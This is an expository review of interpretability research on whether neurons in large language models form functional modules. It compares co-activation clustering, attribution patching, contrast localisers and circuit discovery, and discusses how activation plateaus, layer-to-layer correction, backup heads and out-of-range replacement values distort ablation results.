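Large language models contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of neurons, the hidden units in the feed-forward part of each layer. Two groups have reported that these neurons form modules resembling human skills such as mathematics or social reasoning. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons that are active on the same texts. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that affect a model's answers. The two methods can select different neurons in the same model, even when both work as intended.

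### Neurons active on the same texts

Yu and colleagues studied the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba. They gave each model 7,000 prompts on seven topics: coding, mathematics, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For every neuron and prompt, they averaged the absolute value of the activation over all tokens. They then standardized each neuron's values, so a value of 1 means that the neuron is one standard deviation more active than its average across the prompts.

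Next, they divided the neurons into K groups and the prompts into K groups, and paired each group of neurons with one group of prompts. The score of such a division is

L = ξ × B

The first factor, activation modularity (ξ), is the average rescaled activation over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt in matching groups. The second, the balance score, is

B = K / Σₖ (1 / (|Uₖ| |Sₖ|))

where |Uₖ| is the number of neurons in group k and |Sₖ| is the number of prompts. B is a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if even one group is tiny. Yu and colleagues added it because maximising ξ alone could give one very large module and many trivial ones.

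The search starts from an ordinary clustering. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to whichever group gives the highest L, keeping the prompts' groups fixed. It then does the same for the prompts, keeping the neurons' groups fixed, and alternates between the two until nothing moves. Like the Louvain algorithm, it can get stuck at a partition that no single move improves.

The algorithm scored higher on L than five standard clustering methods in every test. For ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 25.2 million, compared with 16.9 million for the best alternative. But the other methods were not designed to maximise L, so this result is better evidence about the search than about the modules it found.

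The balance score also strongly influences where the boundaries go. B is highest when all the groups are equal in size. The 7-billion-parameter model has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, so its maximum B for ten modules and 7,000 prompts is about 37.1 million. The partition reached 35.9 million, or 97% of the maximum, and the percentage was about 95% or more for all three models and every number of modules tested. The method therefore produces modules of nearly equal size, whether or not the network's functions need similar numbers of neurons.

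In an example with 100 neurons and 100 prompts, 90 neurons have a rescaled activation of +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, and the other ten do the reverse. The correct division has a perfect ξ of 1 and a B of 900, so L is 900. If the prompts stay in their correct groups and 14 neurons move from the large module to the small one, ξ falls to 0.72 but B rises to 1,824, and L rises to 1,313, the highest value for any number of moves. The small module then has 24 neurons, 14 of which belong in the large one.

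#### One module per neuron

Yu and colleagues required every neuron and every prompt to belong to exactly one module, which they describe as a simplification. They suggest assigning each neuron to its main function, then using its activation to find other functions it takes part in. They also note that earlier searches for neurons active on chosen topics found sets that overlapped considerably. Because the one-module rule prevents such overlap, its absence from the results is not evidence that the network's functions are separate. The rule also puts neurons that respond to no particular topic into modules.

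The choice of prompts also made the topics easier to separate. The researchers kept only prompts that fitted exactly one of the seven categories, which excluded, for example, mathematical problems that also involve programming. The boundaries might be less clear on ordinary text, where topics mix.

#### Predicting topics from module activity

To validate the modules, Yu and colleagues calculated each module's average activity on a prompt and trained a linear classifier to predict the topic from these averages. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 82% of 1,400 new prompts, compared with 79% for the best of the other clusterings and 14% for guessing. The modules therefore carry a lot of information about the topic, but only slightly more than those from K-means, a much simpler method.

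A neuron's activity can indicate the topic of a prompt without affecting what the model writes about it. In the paper and its supplement, Yu and colleagues did not delete any modules or measure the modules' effects on the output. They interpreted each module's low activity on the other modules' prompts as a sign of minimal interaction, but this activity is a response to text, and the same pattern could appear even if one module strongly influenced another.

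They named each module by giving another language model the prompts that activated it most and asking what those prompts had in common. In one example with five modules, the answers were instructions to adopt a persona, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming problems. Several of these describe the form of a prompt rather than an operation the model performs. A shared feature of the input, such as the prompt's language, would be enough to make neurons with unrelated functions active together.

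Other findings suggest a functional organisation more strongly. When the researchers asked for 20 modules instead of ten, a programming module in the 3-billion-parameter model split into more specialised ones, such as debugging and software development. The neurons in a module for short queries and information retrieval were concentrated in the first two layers, while those in the programming module were most common in layer 23. But this difference in depth would also appear if early layers detect simple features of a prompt and later layers detect complicated ones, so it does not show which neurons work together.

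### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues wanted neurons that matter for particular answers. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a separate network in the human brain:

| Domain | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Arithmetic, logic, predicting what computer code prints |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Whether an object floats or sinks |
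| Social reasoning | 9 | What somebody feels after losing a competition |

Each task consists of minimal pairs, two prompts that differ in a small detail that changes the right answer. For instance, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers used only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly, and only tasks where it did so for at least 60% of pairs.

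The direct way to find out whether a neuron matters is to run the model on one prompt, replace the neuron's activation with its value from the other, and see how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for each neuron, and the models had between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once using derivatives. The score of neuron i is

attributionᵢ = Σ (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

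The neuron's activation is zᵢ on the original prompt and z′ᵢ on the alternative. The quantity m is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, where logits are the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The sum runs over all the pairs in the task. Han and colleagues measured activations at the last token before the answer.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and its derivative is 0.2. Its score for this pair is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so replacing 2.0 with 0.5 should reduce the preference for "are" by about 0.3. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same for both prompts or if it has no effect on the answer. The formula therefore multiplies an upstream quantity, how much the prompts change the neuron's activation, by a downstream one, how much that activation affects the answer.

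The formula also handles the earlier multiplication example, c = u × v, where signed effects average to zero, because it measures the effect on the right answer instead. If the task is to give the sign of c and the alternative prompt flips u, then the difference in u and the derivative with respect to u always have the same sign, so every pair adds a positive amount to the score.

The formula is exact only if the answer changes in proportion to the activation. Gradient-based attribution can be an unreliable approximation of causal effects (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026), so Han and colleagues also replaced activations directly.

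### Neurons shared between tasks

The team applied this method to six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In each of the six models, overlap was between 3.5 and 5.9 times as high within domains as across them.

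On this measure, an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks share roughly 23% of their top neurons, so even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, far more than the 0.1% expected if the sets were random. The domains therefore use noticeably different neurons, with some overlap.

Han and colleagues then clustered the tasks by their overlap, without using the domain labels, and cut the resulting tree into four groups. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand score of 0.78, which is good evidence that the labels correspond to something in the models. However, the researchers chose four groups to match their hypothesis and picked tasks to represent each domain. A collection with more tasks that combine skills, such as word problems about money or stories that depend on physics, might not divide so neatly.

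The mix of tasks also affects the averages. Nearly half of the tasks involve formal reasoning, and they make up 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. Many of these tasks are closely related, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. But the result doesn't depend on them alone, since overlap was also higher within each of the other three domains than across domains.

#### Replacing the neurons

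To test the neurons' causal role, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model performed another, replaced their activations with those from the other task's alternative prompt. This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The average drop within domains was 32.0 points for formal reasoning, 20.4 for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the within-domain average to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between drops within and across domains was not statistically significant.

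This is a stronger test than deleting a task's own neurons and finding that performance on that task gets worse, because the domains predicted how intervening on neurons chosen using one task would affect a different task.

Using activations from the alternative prompt as replacements makes the contrast larger, though. They favour the wrong answer, which increases the damage within a domain. They also make it hard to detect that a task depends on neurons from another domain. For example, the two versions of a physics question may describe a rubber duck and an iron chain in equally grammatical sentences. Neurons that handle grammar may have almost the same activations on both, so swapping the activations changes little, even if the model needs those neurons to understand the question.

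Replacing activations with their average or with zero is a better test of that dependence. Han and colleagues tried both on Qwen2.5-32B, a larger member of the family that Yu and colleagues studied. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain and on tasks in other domains:

| Domain of the neurons | Alternative prompt: same / other | Average: same / other | Zero: same / other |
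|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is still greater within each domain, so the basic finding holds. But the drops are much smaller, especially for physical and social reasoning. Without misleading activations, the model can still do most of these tasks fairly well after losing the top neurons, perhaps because many other neurons contribute.

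The separation between domains is clearest among the few neurons with the strongest effects and weakens as neurons with smaller effects are included. When the team took the top 5% for each task instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of only 1.4. Replacing that many neurons in Qwen2.5-32B reduced accuracy by 43 points within domains and 17 points across them.

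#### Wording, answers and ability

Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words. To check whether this could explain the clusters, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Of these groupings, the closest to the four domains used SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. Its adjusted Rand score was 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Counting shared words scored 0.12, and using Qwen2.5-32B's representations of individual tokens scored 0.04.

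Using regression, the researchers also found that two tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The estimated effect of sharing a domain was 0.38 to 0.47 when they controlled for similarity with the three cruder measures, but 0.14 when they used SBERT. Better measures of meaning might reduce it further.

These controls cover the prompts but not the answers. The activations come from the token just before the answer, where some neurons probably help to produce a particular type of word. All nine arithmetic tasks require a number, so they could share neurons that help to produce numbers even if the model calculated sums and products separately. A shared answer type is less likely to explain the overlap among the physical tasks, whose answers range from "sinks" to "dissolves", although seven of those nine tasks share a template. Comparing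 tasks from different domains that have the same possible answers would help to show whether the overlap comes from the type of answer.

As another control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions of a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks but less than 10% of the time in each of the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. It did worse than chance in those domains because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, but only 1.6 times when the language tasks were left out. The team concludes that the modules appear only in models that can do the tasks.

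This makes it less likely that the analysis would find the four domains whatever model it was applied to. But GPT-2 small also differs from the larger models in size, training data and the range of concepts it can represent. Comparing checkpoints of a single model from before and after it learns to reason about physics would separate that ability from these other differences.

### Groups of neurons and groups of tasks

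The two studies use the word "module" for different things. Yu and colleagues assign each neuron to one module, while Han and colleagues group tasks by the neurons they share. Han and colleagues select 0.1% of a model's neurons for each of 46 tasks, so their sets include at most 4.6% of the neurons. The rest are not used in the grouping, and a neuron can appear in the sets for several domains.

The methods also select neurons for different properties. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a prompt contains arithmetic and responds equally to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Yu and colleagues' method would probably put it in a mathematics module, but its attribution score would be zero because it does not distinguish the two sums. A neuron that distinguishes them and affects the answer could have a high attribution score, but might be only slightly more active on mathematical prompts than on others. The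 two methods could therefore select almost entirely different neurons for mathematics in the same model without either being wrong.

Neither study traces how a disturbance spreads from neuron to neuron, so neither shows that neurons interact strongly within its groups and weakly with the rest of the network. Attribution patching measures each neuron's effect only on the network's final answer. As in the digit classifiers, neurons with similar effects need not influence each other. Two modules can also serve different tasks while exchanging a lot of information. Han and colleagues list how different systems pass information to one another as a topic for future work.

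Given the differences in size and purpose, neither study refutes the other. The two could be compared directly, since both included Qwen2.5 models. One could partition a single model's neurons by co-activity, replace the activations of one module at a time, and measure the effects on Han and colleagues' tasks. Repeating this with random groups that match each module's number of neurons in every layer would show how much of the damage depends on where the module boundaries lie.

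### Units chosen by contrast

Earlier research selected units by their activity and also tested them causally. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure called a localiser from brain imaging. Neuroscientists use it to find a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, each 12 words long, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They then selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably larger for sentences.

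In tests on ten models, setting the language units to zero clearly reduced performance on three sets of language tests, even when as few as 0.125% of all units were removed. Removing the same number of random units had little effect. Five models shown as examples still completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy" and an animal after losing a random 1% of their units, but produced nonsense without their language units.

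Selecting units by contrast is an upstream method, because it depends only on what makes a unit active. The ablation then tests whether the selected units matter. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the damage from ablation could come from outlier units rather than from a language network. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select these outliers, and disturbing them even slightly can ruin a model's output. Random units are a weak control because few of them are outliers. A better control would use units whose activations are typically as large as those of the selected units.

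The breadth of the damage also counts against a separate language module. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand prompts, and so fails at any task put into words. But in Han and colleagues' study, replacing language neurons barely affected reasoning. The interventions were very different. Han and colleagues changed a tenth of the share of units that AlKhamissi and colleagues did, chose them for their effect on specific answers, and left the residual stream in place. Zeroing an entry of the residual stream removes everything earlier layers wrote there, whatever its purpose.

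The same approach gave mixed results for other skills. AlKhamissi and colleagues used hard and easy arithmetic to look for units for demanding reasoning. To look for units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, they used stories about false beliefs and about misleading photographs. They found evidence of specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and theory-of-mind units in four.

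A larger follow-up with two of the same authors had more negative results. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Removing the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random units did. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing units selected with arithmetic also affected performance on theory-of-mind tests more than removing units selected with the belief stories did.

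The units that responded most to a task were no more necessary for it than others, so strong activity did not indicate importance. The small number of stimuli may be part of the reason. The belief localiser used only ten stories of each type, which is enough to find the corresponding areas in a human brain but very few for ranking tens or hundreds of thousands of units.

Some later studies using localisers have been more encouraging. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that ablating theory-of-mind units in 20 models generally impaired the models' grasp of implied meaning. However, the study used the least active units as its control, and Jamaa and colleagues' results suggest that these can be important too. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected units by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, and found that several kinds of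 agreement rely on the same units. This fits the overlap among Han and colleagues' language tasks.

### Circuits for form and function

Hanna and colleagues used a causal method from the start. They asked whether models separate formal language skills, such as grammar and word meanings, from functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. For each of ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform the task while the rest of the network takes its activations from an altered prompt.

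Their units were the connections between attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward blocks. They estimated the effect of each connection with a refined version of attribution patching that measures the derivative at several points between the two prompts, because the simple version is often inaccurate. They then added the most important connections until the circuit recovered 85% of the model's performance, using the measure

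F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the performance of the whole model, m_C is that of the circuit, and m_∅ is that of the model when every activation comes from the altered prompt. This requirement is stricter than an ablation test because the circuit has to be nearly sufficient for the task by itself, while deleting a group of units can ruin performance even if many other units are also needed.

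The circuits for different tasks overlapped little, whether the tasks were formal or functional. The median overlap, on the measure that Han and colleagues used, was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The highest overlap was 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital, which are almost the same task. Grouping tasks by overlap did not separate the formal tasks from the functional ones.

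Every circuit included all the feed-forward blocks. Removing the connections that all the circuits shared cut the circuits to half their size or less, but barely changed the median overlap, from 0.11 to 0.10. A partition that assigned each component to one task could not represent these shared blocks well.

Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they ran the circuit for one task on another. On the measure above, a circuit would score 1 if it did the other task as well as the whole model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two types. The formal tasks formed their own cluster, and the separation was sharper when the researchers built circuits from whole components or individual neurons.

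The same causal estimates support different conclusions about modules, depending on how the analyst compares them. Measuring overlap counts every connection equally, while running one task's circuit on another task gives more weight to connections with large effects. Hanna and colleagues prefer the second comparison for that reason. But a median of 0.11 means that a circuit for one formal task usually recovers little of the model's performance on another, which is weak support for a single shared language module.

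Han and colleagues found a much stronger separation than Hanna and colleagues, but the two results can be partly reconciled. Han and colleagues studied larger models and split functional skills into three domains instead of treating them as one. They also kept only the top 0.1% of neurons, while Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits needed a much larger share of each model to reach 85% of performance. When Han and colleagues relaxed their threshold to 5%, most of the separation disappeared. The strongest neurons for a task may therefore be specialised while the full set it needs is largely shared.

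### Both methods on the same model

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped the attention heads of three models by co-activation, then tested the groups by ablation. For 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single earlier token, and marked the head as "on" when that strength was above the head's own median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate how well each head's state could be predicted from each other head's, holding the remaining heads constant. Like partial correlation, this is meant to reduce indirect links. Xu clustered the results and chose one promising group per test, partly by comparing the clusters with known types of head.

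In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, ablating the chosen group did more harm than ablating random groups of the same size. The contrast was clearest in OLMo 1B on natural text. Setting the ten chosen heads to zero reduced the share of correctly predicted tokens from 28% to 10% and raised the loss by 1.44, while ablating random groups slightly lowered the loss.

Part of that gap may come from the heads' position. All ten were in the first two layers, which feed all later layers, while Xu's general procedure draws random heads from the whole model. In tests on artificial sequences with random heads from the same layers, the chosen group raised the loss by only about two standard deviations more than the random heads did. Each comparison also used only five random groups. The results support using co-activation to find important heads, but they are weak evidence that it draws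 the modules' boundaries correctly.

In each layer, the third model, OLMoE, sends each token through a few of 64 feed-forward "experts". On natural text, its co-activation clusters were unrelated to the known types of head. Xu then sorted the prompts by which experts they used and repeated the clustering within each set. One set produced clusters that matched the known types significantly better than clusters from random sets of prompts did. But ablating the best candidate group improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 on the prompts where Xu had found the group and by 1.25 on the others. The heads in this group were therefore not doing useful work together on those prompts, even though the statistical pattern was real.

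Xu formed the groups from co-activation alone, so the study does not show where a causal method would have put the boundaries. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) comes closer to comparing the two approaches directly, for a small set of heads in a model that has to work out which of two people receives an object. Earlier research had identified backup heads, which take over when the heads that normally supply the name are removed. One method selected heads that were active together with others in the intact model, while another selected heads whose causal effect grew after the main heads were removed.

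The known backups belonged to a group of heads that were active together, so co-activation helped show where to look. Freezing the heads selected by co-activation also reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.97, compared with 0.90 for the heads selected by causal effect. But freezing the causally selected heads came much closer to reproducing the effect of removing the known backups. Co-activation would have looked like the better method in a test that measured only the amount of damage, as the deletion tests on image classifiers did.

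## Language models that absorb or compensate for interventions

Deleting heads one at a time would have missed the backup heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Common input is the main source of error for correlation, whereas errors with interventions come from how the network responds. A small change can fade before it reaches the output, later layers can compensate for a deletion, and a large change can activate connections that ordinary text never uses.

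### Activation plateaus

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, describe how the effect of an intervention can fade in GPT-2 small. They took the residual stream vector at a text's last token in an early layer and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's next-token predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change at once. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is called an activation plateau.

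Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a model's residual stream in a straight line from its value on one text to its value on another. When the texts were unrelated, the model's output stayed close to its output on the first text, then jumped and stayed close to its output on the second. The jump was steeper in larger models and later in training, while in untrained models the output changed almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families, but not in Gemma.

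Plateaus are a problem for any graph built from derivatives, because a derivative taken at a real activation tends to measure the network where it is least sensitive. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that in GPT-2 Large each layer flattens the plateaus further and sharpens the boundary between them. Holding the outputs of the feed-forward blocks fixed removed the plateaus, while doing the same to attention made little difference. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary.

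To see how large the error can be, let α run from 0 (the first text) to 1 (the second), and let the output be

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − 0.5)))

Going from one text to the other changes y by almost exactly 1. The derivative at α = 0 predicts a change of only 0.0009, which makes a real link look absent, while the derivative at α = 0.5 predicts a change of 5.

The simplest remedy is to make the full change and measure the result. This needs a separate run for each unit, whereas attribution patching estimates the effects of all units at once. The experimenter must also choose the size of the change, and large changes can blur boundaries, as wide perturbations did in the chaotic maps.

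Integrated gradients are a remedy that takes less computation. The method averages the derivative over several points along the path and multiplies the average by the distance. In the example, five evenly spaced points give 1.14 and ten give 0.998. Each point requires one more forward and backward pass, regardless of the number of units. But if all the units move along the path together, the method divides their joint effect among them, and a unit's share may not equal its effect when it changes alone.

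Fading does not necessarily move module boundaries, because perturbation modularity divides by the total effect, but it can move them if some effects shrink more than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured one kind of uneven shrinking in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B. They perturbed the stream along directions associated with a single concept, such as gender or wealth, and along mixtures of two such directions. They summarised the results with an exponent p. It is 2 if perturbations along mixtures leave the plateau as easily as those along single directions, and higher if mixtures need a larger perturbation.

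The median exponent p was 2.3 for concept directions and close to 2 for random ones. The difference was consistent but small in practical terms, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own. In a toy model with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, which would still mean a push only 12 to 15% larger.

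Overall sensitivity varied much more. On one measure, the most responsive direction produced about 70 times the response of the least responsive. If an experimenter uses the same perturbation size for all directions, some may still be on their plateau while others are far beyond it.

Plateaus also don't protect everything a model does. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest steering push that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within five percentage points was only 1% of the stream's size. By comparison, a 40-degree rotation moves the stream by 68% of its length. The two experiments differ in model, direction and measure, but they show that a perturbation with a negligible effect on one behavior can damage another.

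### Layers that reverse the previous layer

A perturbation can also disappear within a single layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's contribution tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The cosine between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining.

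Patrawala and colleagues intervened on a layer's contribution and found that the next layer responded to it. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model.

The reversal occurred only in some directions. Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian to find how the second layer responds to a nudge in each direction in the stream. Among the fifty directions most strongly present in the first layer's contribution, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance, many had a response near −1 and others a response near 0.5. A response of −1 means the second layer cancels the nudge completely, while a response of 0.5 means it increases the nudge by half.

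The choice of what to measure can therefore determine whether a link exists, which can affect where module boundaries fall. The first nudge produces an edge of weight 1 in a graph based on what the next layer writes, because that graph uses absolute values. It produces no edge in a graph based on what remains in the stream. The first graph is better for finding units that interact, and the second for predicting how far a disturbance spreads.

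This mechanism can't fully explain plateaus, because GPT-2 has them but was one of the two families without systematic reversal. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give a broader account based on Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. They found that real activations lie in separate regions that pull in nearby points, with a barrier between the regions of unrelated texts. Pushing an activation across a barrier can have a lasting effect. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving just the first token of a reply into the region associated with refusal made the model refuse a harmless request, and the activations of later tokens then fell in that region too.

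Language models sometimes recover from activation steering as they continue writing, but this seems to be rare. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B did so in 3.8% of its steered responses, while the other models tested did so in under 1%.

### Backups and redundant units

Deleting units one at a time can miss a link even when the effects of deletion don't fade. Suppose a later unit outputs c = max(a, b), and a and b are both 1. Lowering either one alone to 0 leaves c at 1, but lowering both to 0 reduces c to 0. Tests of single units would therefore leave a and b out of c's module, although c depends only on them.

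If b is slightly weaker than a, the methods disagree with one another. For a = 1 and b = 0.9, with 0 as the replacement value, they give these effects on c:

| Test | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative times the change in activation | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, lowering both together | 1 | 0 |
| Deleting one while the other stays | 0.1 | 0 |
| Deleting one after the other has gone | 1 | 0.9 |

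The gradient methods find the main unit but not its backup. Only the last test, a joint intervention, finds both.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing 1,209 factual statements. For each attention layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much the score fell once later layers had responded. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the direct effect, even though the replacement can also break later computations, which should lower the score further. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss.

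McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, although researchers had suspected that dropout teaches networks to cope with missing parts. They identified two mechanisms, which have different consequences for modules. In the first, a later attention layer contributes more after the deletion, like b in the example. In the second, late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lower it less after the deletion. If a layer adds 1 and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, deleting the layer lowers the score by only 0.3, which correctly measures the layer's net contribution. There is a good case for putting the layer and those neurons in one module because they also interact in the intact network, whereas a backup may do nothing until the main unit is deleted.

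Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for repair of single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The model partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. The neurons responsible for the repair also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

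Some of the repair comes from normalisation rather than backup. Before producing its predictions, the model divides the stream by a factor proportional to its size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by the new factor magnifies everything that remains. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score of 15, and deleting it magnifies the rest by 2%. The new score is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and normalisation has made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

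An experimenter can remove this part of the repair by holding the normalisation factor at its original value, which takes little compute. Holding all later components at their original values removes the rest too, but it leaves only the direct effect, so it also removes all the links through later units that a search for modules is meant to find.

These measurements come from old models. The reversal found by Patrawala and colleagues suggests that newer models also compensate for missing contributions, but it does not show how much of a deletion's effect they restore. Rushing and Nanda argue that most searches for important components still work despite partial repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Partial repair is a bigger problem for drawing module boundaries, which often depend on moderate effects. If the amount of repair differs between units, it can change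 which side of a boundary a unit falls on.

#### The cost of joint tests

Testing n units one at a time takes n runs per input, and testing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. Testing every pair would take 499,500 runs for 1,000 units, and about 140 billion for the roughly 530,000 feed-forward neurons in the largest model that Yu and colleagues studied. Testing pairs also misses sets of three units that can all replace one another, and 1,000 units contain about 166 million sets of three.

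Deleting units in groups can take far fewer runs. Suppose one redundant pair is among 1,000 units and the others don't matter. If deleting either half of the units has no effect but deleting both halves does, each half contains one member of the pair. The experimenter can keep the first half deleted and find the member in the second half by deleting part of it at a time, halving the set of candidates with each run. The experimenter then keeps only that member deleted and searches the first half the same way. The whole search takes about 20 runs. In a language model, though, deleting half the units would destroy every ability, so this method works only within a small set of candidates.

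*Conditional Co-Ablation* used a more practical approach, deleting the known main units first and then testing each remaining unit one at a time. This takes n further runs and requires already knowing at least some of the main units.

Checking a proposed partition is easier than finding one. With ten modules, deleting each module and each pair of modules takes 55 runs per input, plus runs with random groups for comparison. These deletions can reveal modules that back each other up, but not which unit inside a module is the backup. A joint effect is also measured for a set of units, while Newman's Q requires a weight for each edge. If c = max(a, b), for example, the analyst would need a rule for dividing the joint effect of a and b between the edges a–c and b–c.

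### Replacement values outside the normal range

If the network absorbs natural-sized changes, an experimenter may use larger ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports attempts to make a Qwen and a Llama model give a different answer by inserting activations from a run that produced that answer. Inserting them at every layer worked on all 64 prompts. Inserting them at one layer achieved about 1% of that effect in Qwen and none in Llama. Steering vectors at the same layer achieved 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times the size of the natural change. Shrinking them to natural size left less than 2% of the effect.

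A deletion can also move activations out of their normal range, depending on what replaces the original value. Rushing and Nanda tested the three usual replacements on one head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head contributed most. The normalisation factor fell on every token when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% of tokens when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output on other text. For another head, setting the output to zero could raise the right token's score, even though the head had been helping. That head was in the last layer, so only normalisation could have caused the rise. A graph of effects might therefore show this helpful head as harmful.

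Replacing an activation with its average is usually less disruptive than replacing it with zero, but the average may also be a value that never occurs. For example, the average of the activations from two unrelated texts is halfway between them, close to where Janiak and colleagues saw the output jump.

Values resampled from real data seem safest, but only if the experimenter takes them together from the same activation. Finlayson and colleagues made synthetic activations by taking each entry of the stream from a different real activation. The entries were realistic individually but not in combination, and the models processed them differently from real activations. Real activations usually grow in length from layer to layer, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. Even synthetic activations that preserved the correlations between entries were easy to detect. At the best layer for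 telling them apart in each model, a real activation grew more than a synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time.

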